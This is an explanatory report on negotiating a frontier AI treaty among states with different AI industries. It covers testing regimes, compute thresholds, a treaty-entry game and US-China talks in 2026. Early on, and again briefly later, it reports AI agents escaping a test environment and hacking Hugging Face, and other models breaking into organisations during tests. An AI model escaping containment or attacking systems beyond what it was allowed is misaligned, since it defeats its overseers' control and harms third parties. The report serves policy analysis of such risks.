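# Negotiating a frontier AI agreement among states with different AI industries

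## What a frontier AI agreement would contain and who would negotiate it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the work of building them. A frontier AI agreement is any joint commitment by states about building, testing or releasing such systems. It could range from a promise to call another government after a serious accident to a treaty that halts all training above a certain size. Governments have signed declarations near the mild end of this range, but agreements at the strict end have only been proposed.

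Most arguments for an agreement start from harm that crosses borders. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. The risks they list range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to the loss of human control over AI systems, and they note that experts disagree about how likely or how near the worst cases are. Many of these researchers doubt that national law alone is adequate, partly because competing states may neglect safety if each regulates on its own. The supply chain for AI hardware is also global, so checking what a developer does will probably require several countries to help.

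In 2026 the idea spread from researchers to heads of government. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. In September a group of mostly middle-sized powers jointly called for international oversight, and the Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives these incidents as background.

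States that agree there is a danger can still disagree about who should bear the burden of reducing it. Some states build the most capable systems, some sell the chips and machines needed to build them, and most only use them. A limit on training could take away one state's lead while barely affecting another.

### From incident notices to a pause

The lightest commitment is the incident notice. A state that learns of a serious AI accident on its territory tells the other parties, and no developer has to change what it builds. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such notices. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the channel. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using its new term for AI, short for super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI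 incidents". A government that explains how a system escaped control also reveals where its developers are weak, which makes it hard to draft rules on which events a party must report and how soon.

Shared testing methods go a little further. States agree on how to measure a system's dangerous abilities, but each decides what to do with the results. Much of the Paris Call takes this approach. Governments and AI companies signed the declaration on 9 November 2026 at a meeting convened by President Emmanuel Macron of France. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories undertook to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public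 repository. The United States and China may do something similar on a smaller scale. The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Mandatory testing before release is the first commitment that can delay a product. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September, asks companies to accept such testing, along with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. A treaty would have to turn that request into an enforceable rule, which is difficult given the state of the science. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as immature because small changes in a question's wording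 can shift the result considerably, and nobody can foresee every scenario in which a system might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Negotiators would also have to decide how to interpret test results. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology exam questions is very different from helping an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests dramatic enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty, would instead require developers to produce positive evidence of safety. Who bears the burden of proof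 largely determines the practical effect of a testing rule, because an inconclusive test leads to release if the regulator must prove danger, but to delay if the developer must prove safety.

An agreement would also contain capability thresholds that trigger consultation. States would agree beforehand on a list of abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and meet when a system shows one of them. The September signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate these, along with the agency and the testing regime. A duty to consult would not require any state to stop anything, but it would burden the leader, the state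 whose developers have the most capable systems, more than the others. The leader will normally be the first to cross any threshold, and it would then have to discuss with its rivals how good its newest system is, which is the fact it guards most closely.

Limits on training compute would restrict developers more. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetical steps, that its chips perform. Training with more compute tends to produce a more capable model. Compute is also much easier to monitor than software because it consists of physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ widely.

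| Proposal or law | Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | International regulation |
| Miotti and Wasil, second tier | 10²⁴ | Only a multinational consortium may develop |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop |
| Bilge, upper tier | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Prohibition |
| Robert Trager and co-authors | 10²⁴ | International regulation |
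| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Test results decide whether work may go on |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The model counts as a systemic risk |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | The developer must report |

The proposals in the table all use a training-compute threshold, but the highest is 100,000 times the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is about 300 times the lowest threshold and about one three-hundredth of the American one.

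Any compute threshold would also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about national regulation, think thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training run or also the compute used to improve and run the model afterwards. Each revision would reopen the bargain among states whose industries have changed in the meantime, so signing a compute limit would settle little permanently.

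A pause is the most demanding commitment. It can be general, stopping all work above some level on a set date, or conditional. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional pause, in which developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt any project whose risks it judged unacceptable. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would ban development above an "unacceptable risk" level until adequate controls exist. Governments have not gone nearly this far. The Straits Times noted that the September call does not outright suggest slowing AI down.

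This order is rough, because a commitment's threshold, duration and exceptions matter as much as its type. For example, a six-month pause that applied only to training runs larger than anyone had planned would constrain developers less than a permanent testing regime with a veto over releases.

### Who holds what

The United States and China are the only countries with genuine frontier capability, according to a defence and technology adviser writing in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. He adds that Chinese developers release many models as open weights, which anyone may download and run, and that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already depend on them. An agreement that bound only Western developers would not cover these models. The United States is usually the leader and China the follower, meaning a state whose developers are trying to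 catch up.

France and Canada belong to a second group, with companies that train their own general-purpose models some distance behind the frontier. Investors valued the French company Mistral AI at €11.7 billion in September 2025, far less than the leading American companies. These states have reason to support a compute cap near the frontier, because it might never restrict their own developers and would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. Testing rules would suit them less, because the fixed cost of compliance is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

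Another group of states is home to the companies that supply chips and the equipment to make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around nine in ten of the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside those chips, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and tools that the factories cannot easily get elsewhere. A limit on training could reduce orders for these companies, but it would also make their home states more important, because parties that want to enforce a compute limit will look first at who ships the machines and the chips.

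The Gulf states host data centres. They have energy and capital but depend on imported chips that need American export licences. Abu Dhabi has a campus under construction with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. A rule based on where compute is located would apply directly to the Gulf states, while a rule based on who trains the model would shift the burden to their foreign tenants.

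Most of the world's states mainly use AI that others build. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Brazil, with more than 200 million, are the largest of these that a negotiator has to consider. Their bargaining power comes from their demand for AI. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they get access to markets, but a threat of that kind is effective only when large markets join in. Small user states want protection more than influence. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November that a government buying access to a model must be able to cut it off in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Many small states could do little else in such an emergency. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, counts 500 incident response teams in high-income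 countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

User states also worry that safety rules may be used to keep them out. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries asked during those talks whether safety was "a way to prevent access". She sees more agreement on risk now. The suspicion still affects what such states will ask for. The adviser in The Indian Express recommends that India join any open framework on condition of fair access to compute and models.

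The groups overlap. Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also train their own models, American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China is both a frontier developer and a very large market. A state with two roles can want two different things from the same clause, and its ministries may disagree about which matters more.

### What talks exist in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no body has a mandate to negotiate a binding frontier AI treaty. Several forums discuss the subject, but their organisers explicitly say they are not negotiating such a treaty.

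The broadest effort is at the United Nations. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though he leaves office at the end of December. Three days before Guterres's call, Gill said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use the framework to build national arrangements. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome for the summit and kept military uses of AI off its agenda.

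The American and Chinese governments have a dialogue whose stated purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and 32 states and the European Commission had backed the September call. Both are political statements. One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training runs.

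The talks on autonomous weapons show what a real mandate would look like. In October, seven states proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol on such weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, the group would be open to all parties to the existing weapons convention, meet in Geneva for three sessions totalling twenty-five days in 2027, and have to submit a draft that same year. The proposed timetable was not accepted. After a week of talks in November, the states in the talks agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. They had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Frontier AI has no expert group assigned to draft an agreement and no deadline for a draft.

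### Why a state refuses a deal that is good for the group

A mandate would start the talks, but whether they could end in a treaty depends on what each state expects to happen without one. The value a state places on that expected outcome is its no-agreement value, and the state rejects any deal worth less. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every state whose participation is required prefers to no agreement. In symbols, deal d is in the range if u(i, d) > n(i) for every such state i, where u(i, d) is what the deal is worth to state i and n(i) is that state's no-agreement value.

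Suppose three states are considering a limit on how capable any new AI system may be. State A is the leader, State B is the follower, and State C supplies the equipment both need. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and measure each state's gain or loss compared with having no agreement, which is set at zero.

| State (invented) | Role | Change if all three keep the limit |
|---|---|---|
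| A | Leader | −2 |
| B | Follower | +3 |
| C | Equipment supplier | +4 |
| Total | | +5 |

Suppose A would welcome the lower risk of an accident but values its lead more, so it loses on balance. B gains because it is still below the limit and can keep improving until it catches up. C sells fewer machines but gains overall because it has no systems of its own and would suffer from an accident in someone else's. Together the three are better off by 5. A cost-benefit study would recommend the limit, and a majority vote would pass it by two to one.

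A still refuses, because the capability limit would give it −2, compared with zero under no agreement. No treaty binds a state without its consent. B and C can't go ahead without A, because their gains come mainly from restraint by A, the only state near the limit. A is therefore a necessary party, and the capability limit alone lies outside the bargaining range.

A, B and C may well all accept incident notices. A gives up very little under them, so even a small gain in safety would make them worthwhile, though B and C would gain much less from them than from a limit. This is consistent with what governments signed in 2026. However, governments also sign mild declarations because these are quick to write, so the signings are only weak evidence.

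A party's no-agreement value is a forecast, so it can change. If A came to believe that unrestrained development would bring an accident that set it back more than 2 units, and that the limit would prevent it, A would accept the same limit. If A became convinced that its lead would soon be decisive, it would demand more in return for accepting the limit. The other parties cannot see A's forecast, and A has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. He may have been giving his government's true valuation or opening a negotiation, and the leaders could not have told which from the statement alone.

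A state decides whether to comply separately from whether to join, and it makes that decision later and more than once. It joins if an agreement that everyone keeps is worth more to it than no agreement. It complies if keeping the terms is worth more than breaking them while the others comply, given the chance and consequences of getting caught. A state can therefore have good reason to join an agreement that it will later have good reason to break. Joining may prove little, as the rules for cyberspace show. In 2015 a UN expert group produced eleven norms of responsible behaviour, including one against attacking critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed them. The norms were voluntary, so a government could endorse them with little consequence, whatever its hackers were doing.

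In the invented example, B is the keenest to sign, because it gains +3, but it is also likely to cheat. Once A has stopped at the limit, B could carry on in secret, catch up and then take the lead, which might be worth far more to it than 3. C has a smaller temptation to cheat, because B would pay well for uncounted machines. A can foresee all this before it signs. Its −2 assumed that everyone keeps to the limit, so if A doubts that B will, the agreement is worth less to it than −2.

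## Why the leading and following states want different terms

In the invented example, State A refuses a capability limit because it values its lead more than the safety it would gain. Its −2 combines three judgements: how likely A is to win the race for the most capable AI, how much winning would be worth, and how likely the race is to end in disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) presents a small game that separates these judgements and shows when a state would rather race than join an agreement.

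### The treaty-entry game

The paper is mainly about a proposed tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip that would let one state check how another uses its chips. The game in its appendix doesn't depend on the details of that processor. Two states or blocs each choose whether to keep an agreement or race. If both keep it, they avoid the major risks and the balance of power stays roughly as it is now. If one races, the other does too, and one of them eventually wins unless a catastrophe harms both. The game has four quantities.

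- U(C) is the value of cooperating. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1 and measure everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe. A state with U(W) = 2 values dominance twice as highly as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, through loss of control over AI, war between the racing powers or catastrophic misuse.
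- P(W | D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, that is, to break the agreement.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. A state therefore keeps the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

The left side is a state's expected value from racing, which is the value of winning multiplied by the chance that the race ends without catastrophe and by the chance that this state wins. The right side is the value of cooperating.

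For their example, Aarne and Petrie assume that U(W), the value of winning, is at most 1.5 and that P(doom) is at least 10%. The 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it has would value it at close to 1. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because the respondents were allowing for the possibility that states would coordinate, whereas P(doom) in the game is the risk if states don't.

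At the edge of these ranges, a state keeps the agreement as long as its chance of winning the race is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. Two evenly matched rivals would each expect 0.675 from racing and 1 from the agreement, so both would keep it.

The same calculation applies to the decision to join, except that one state may already be ahead. P(W | D) is then that state's chance of winning without a treaty. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance may still be better off joining, given plausible values for the other inputs. At the edge values of their own example, however, the leader expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement, so it refuses. The follower has a 20% chance and expects only 0.27 from the race, so it gains a great deal by joining. Together they would get 2 from the agreement and 1.35 from the race, so the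 leader is again blocking a deal that would leave them better off in total.

Whether the leader accepts an agreement depends on the inputs. This table gives the expected value of racing for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. The leader refuses wherever that value is above 1.

| Value of winning | P(doom) 5% | P(doom) 10% | P(doom) 20% | P(doom) 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
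| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.96 |

The leader joins once it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17% if winning is worth 1.5, or above 37.5% if winning is worth 2. A leader is therefore most likely to refuse when it is confident of winning, values dominance highly and thinks the race is fairly safe. Nobody can measure any of these inputs. The decision also depends on the government's own estimate of the risk, so a survey of researchers affects the result only if it persuades the people who decide.

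The paper states that cooperation is stable, whatever a state's chance of winning, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W), the value of winning, is 2. If it is 3, the printed rule requires a risk above 33% and the correct one a risk above 67%. The printed rule would count as stable some agreements that a state confident of winning would leave. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 or the 80% case.

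The game probably makes agreement look easier than it would be. It scores defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the expected value of racing would rise from 1.08 to 1.13 for the leader and from 0.27 to 0.49 for the follower. The game also sets the value of cooperating at 1 for both states, as in an agreement between equals, but the follower could offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader.

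### The arguments against a limit

A leading state's simplest objection to limiting new AI systems is that it would give up their benefits. More capable systems might speed up medical research and economic growth, and the leading state's companies would earn much of the money. President Trump has long held that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China to lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But existing systems would stay in use, and a temporary limit would only delay the benefits of new ones. This reply gets weaker the longer the limit lasts, and it does little to reassure a company whose profits depend on being first.

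Leading states also see their lead as protection. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The game partly supports this view. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state almost certain to win could use part of its advantage to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which would make racing attractive again.

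However, a lead does not protect a state from accidents in its own systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A very large lead may also frighten a rival into attacking before it is too late. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes that danger seriously but notes that researchers differ enormously on how likely such a war is. The risk of accidents is much better supported than the risk of war.

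The leader's remaining objection is that it doesn't trust a follower such as B, which has a reason to cheat once the leader has stopped. An agreement can reduce this danger by making each side's duties conditional on the other's compliance. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that rely on checking with ones that build the rules into the chips. A state that relies on checking can return to full speed as soon as it discovers cheating, whereas a state whose chips enforce the rules may need time to unlock them while the cheat pulls ahead. Checking therefore leaves the cheat with a smaller advantage, provided the other state discovers the cheating before it falls too far behind.

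The follower complains instead that a freeze would lock in its inferiority. If everybody stops today, the leader keeps its better systems, and any commercial and military advantages they bring, for as long as the freeze lasts. The follower also distrusts the leader's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls on China's AI development to follow.

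Whether the follower is right depends on the form of the limit. A halt to all training preserves the gap, but a ceiling near the leader's present level lets the follower close it, as B would in the invented example. The follower should also compare a freeze with the race it would otherwise face. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects 0.27 from that race, so it could accept quite unequal terms and still do better than by racing.

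A follower that believes it is catching up will not accept that calculation. Suppose it puts its chance of winning at 50%, while the leader still puts its own at 80%. The follower now expects 0.675 from racing and the leader expects 1.08, for a total of 1.755. The agreement offers them a combined 2, so the joint gain from agreeing has shrunk from 0.65 to about 0.25. The talks could fail even if both states sincerely believe their estimates, which can't both be right.

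Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of assurance that correspond to these positions. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead. It could be a cap on training compute or measured capability, a duty to share access to the best models, a mutual veto over new training runs, or a single joint project. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader continue developing AI but commits it not to use the results to threaten other states' security, for example by building missile defences that would cancel out their nuclear deterrents. Leaders would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee because it lets them keep most of the benefits of their lead.

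The follower has good reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee, because a sovereignty guarantee can list only the dangerous technologies that people can already foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appears, the follower may be too far behind in technology and wealth to have much bargaining power. It does better to press early, while its military and economic strength still gives it leverage. The leader has an incentive to delay, since its bargaining position improves as its lead grows.

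### Why a follower may not believe a promise of restraint

A sovereignty guarantee helps the follower only if the follower believes it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which means that a state can get its way in every field indefinitely. They don't claim that AI will make this possible, but a rival government that fears it might would still need a credible guarantee.

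One difficulty is that power shifts after a state makes its promise. Other states can punish it for breaking the promise at first, but the promise matters most once they no longer can. Penalties that look heavy today, such as lost trade or a damaged reputation, may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger.

The leader's intentions may also change, because its officials change and because power may alter the ones who stay. At Shenzhen, Trump told President Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That assurance depends on both men staying in office, so it is of limited use to a government planning decades ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, which quotes the remark, points out that the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the midterm elections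 had left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised.

Patell and Guest model the problem formally. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A sends a signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would harm both. If B holds back, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it, which would hurt B more than the war would have.

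Suppose A has made a public pledge and will suffer a penalty m if it breaks it. An aggressive A would gain V from exploiting its advantage, so it keeps the pledge only if m is at least V. This condition is hard to meet because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments would have lost much of their ability to retaliate.

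Spending money up front to prove good faith does not solve this either. Wasteful spending normally signals sincerity because only a sincere party would find it worth the expense. Here an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, since it also keeps its chance to dominate. It would spend the same amount and wait, so B could not use the spending to tell the two types apart.

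More promising measures would penalize exploitation when a state attempts it, or make it impossible. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It would be hard to choose a number of chips large enough to deter a vastly richer country but small enough for Congress to accept today. An aggressive United States might also take the chips back by force.

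Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes the option altogether. An example would be AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, whoever gives the order. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that no secret systems existed and that the known ones would not help build successors without the safeguard. Even if the AI never took part in an attack, its ordinary scientific research could produce new weapons.

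The problem becomes easier if the follower doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it for conquest. With invented chances of 30%, 50% and 20% for these three steps, each assuming the one before, the chance of conquest is 3%. Patell and Guest think that a combination of modest measures might then be enough, including regular diplomacy, a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force, and published rules for how government AI systems behave.

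But their standard is low for a treaty. They ask what would stop an adversary from starting a war, which is a terrible option for it anyway. A following state would risk far less by refusing an agreement that leaves it behind than by starting a war, so it will probably demand stronger assurances before signing.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump's and Xi's public statements on AI were far apart before their September summit in Washington. Weeks before the summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow development, so that the country would keep its dominance over China. He then wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports both of Trump's statements and Xi's call to ensure that AI always remains under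 human control.

Trump gave a different account of the Chinese position after the meetings. According to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that China wanted to stop America's progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the United States would stay ahead. This contradicts the other account, that China wanted to leave things as they were. Xi's quoted remarks fit neither account well. He asked for human control and careful management of the rivalry, but didn't call for an American halt or offer to hold back Chinese developers.

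The summit produced the incident channel and the dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. The White House promised in its fact sheet that the next exchange would take place by November, but the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives no opening date for the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would accelerate work on military crisis communications.

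The White House announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson acknowledged the American term but did not commit China to using it. In a statement quoted by Al Bayan, the spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording the United States had adopted, and suggested further discussion as the technology develops.

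Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to address AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) presents Xi's words as a general principle about AI.

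US officials gave the American version the next day, before the White House had issued a written account of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is narrower than Xi's principle because it covers only military decisions, but it is closer to a specific rule that a state could violate.

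*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military commitment will work. The two sides would have to define both a major operation and human involvement. Involvement could mean that an officer examines the evidence for each strike, or merely that somebody approves a plan that a machine has written.

Trump also said at the White House on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reports that no details followed on what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The dialogue had made little more public progress. According to The Korea Times, the exchange promised for November was probably the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. An hour in which two leaders must also discuss trade, Iran and Taiwan leaves little time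 for technical work on AI. Trade talks had moved faster. Officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United States refused anything that would slow its own developers. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that same month that it also rejected worldwide rules, and it tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objected to those controls. Its reluctance to accept limits is harder to document because Xi's public statements were about communication and control, which Beijing can support without agreeing to a specific limit.

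The United States and China also prefer different forums. Trump spoke of guardrails for "the two of us", while China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. These preferences fit their positions in the race. A follower can expect support in a wide forum, because many states there would like to see the leader restrained and to get access to its technology. The leader would face more demands in such a forum and can get most of what it needs from its main rival alone. But China's support for broad coordination is only weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit, because the most likely limits would affect American developers first.

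### Why they agreed on these items and not on limits

The treaty-entry game helps to explain the difference. A measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe without changing anyone's chance of winning benefits both states, even while they keep racing. If incident notices and human control over military decisions reduce P(doom) from 10% to 8%, the leader's expected payoff from racing rises from 1.08 to 1.10 and the follower's rises very slightly, to 0.276, so neither has a reason to refuse these measures.

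A capability limit also changes who is likely to win. If a limit halved the risk from 10% to 5% but reduced the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 70%, the leader would refuse, because its expectation would fall to about 1.00 while the follower's would rise to 0.43. Even for a measure that removed the risk entirely, the leader would give up at most eight percentage points of its chance of winning. Bessent made a similar distinction when he told CNBC that the military commitment had "nothing to do with competition".

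That commitment is easy to make for other reasons as well. Commanders already want people in charge of major operations, because a system that starts a war by mistake endangers its own side. The wording is also vague and the two presidents announced no inspections, so each government can decide for itself what it has promised. Their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a precise rule that the other side could check.

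Domestic politics may explain the timing. James Chen, a professor of diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterms. A president looking for a quick success would choose something that required no new law and no sacrifice from American companies. This explanation and the one from the game could both be true, and the public record isn't enough to distinguish them. The record also doesn't show that anybody formally proposed a capability limit. Trump said in September that the leaders had not spent much time on AI, so there may be no limit because neither side raised one.

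The joint guardrails are the most interesting item because the president behind them had "repeatedly dismissed fears" that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In November he said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at the time from growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If winning is worth 1.5 and the leading state has an 80% chance of winning, it will switch from refusing an agreement to accepting one if its estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 17%. A series of frightening incidents could plausibly raise a government's estimate that much. But the two sides have not said what the guardrails would restrict, so the guardrails may turn out to be another measure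 that leaves the race unchanged.

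## How states with different AI industries form a common position

The United States and China can each negotiate alone. Other states have less to bargain with, so some have begun to act as a group. A common position is the set of terms that such a group has agreed to defend in wider talks. Before joining one, a government has to find out which terms it can get accepted at home, where the companies the rules would bind are usually among the first to give their views.

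### Bargaining abroad and at home

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, called this double task a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At the international level, negotiators agree on a draft. At the domestic level, each seeks approval for it, either through a formal vote or informally from the ministries, companies and interest groups whose cooperation the government needs. People at home can accept or reject the draft but can't amend it, because any change would reopen the talks abroad. A government's win-set is the set of international deals it could get approved at home. An agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all the necessary parties overlap.

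A win-set can exclude a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. If a testing rule costs one developer a great deal and makes every citizen slightly safer, the developer will fight the rule much harder than citizens will defend it. Voting rules can also shrink the win-set. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 of its 100 members can block one that the president and most voters want.

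Suppose two states are negotiating how strictly to test new AI models, on an invented scale from 0 (no rule) to 100 (no release without an inspector's consent). State F is home to a large developer, while State G only uses AI. G's parliament would reject anything below 40 as worthless. If the two governments split the difference, the result depends on what F's parliament will accept.

| Situation in State F (invented) | Strictest rule F could approve | Overlap with G | Midpoint |
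|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stay neutral | 60 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| The developer fears losses and campaigns against the rule | 46 | 40 to 46 | 43 |
| The campaign goes further | 35 | None | No deal |
| Companies expect gains and support the rule | 70 | 40 to 70 | 55 |

The developer's opposition narrows F's win-set and gets F a milder rule, 43 instead of 50. F's negotiator can truthfully tell G that the parliament will accept nothing stricter. Putnam took this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had argued that a negotiator with little freedom at home can be stronger abroad. The advantage disappears if the campaign succeeds too well, because at 35 the two states have nothing to agree on. G must also believe the claim, which F has an incentive to exaggerate. Public opposition from a company makes the claim more credible, so a negotiator may privately welcome it.

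Support from companies widens the win-set, which makes a deal more likely but weakens F's bargaining position. A company that already tests its models thoroughly may want a rule that makes its rivals pay for the same tests. A July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, which Fortune (2026) reported, called for ways to verify a slowdown, rules that apply to every company at the same time, and coordination between countries in building the tools for this. A developer that would fight a limit on itself alone might accept one that could be verified and also applied to its rivals.

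A company's attitude toward an agreement also depends on what it faces without one. Fortune reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting some frontier systems and allowing the release of others, with few published rules. It also reports that export controls made Anthropic's newest models unavailable for several weeks. A company in that position might prefer a predictable international rule to unpredictable national orders.

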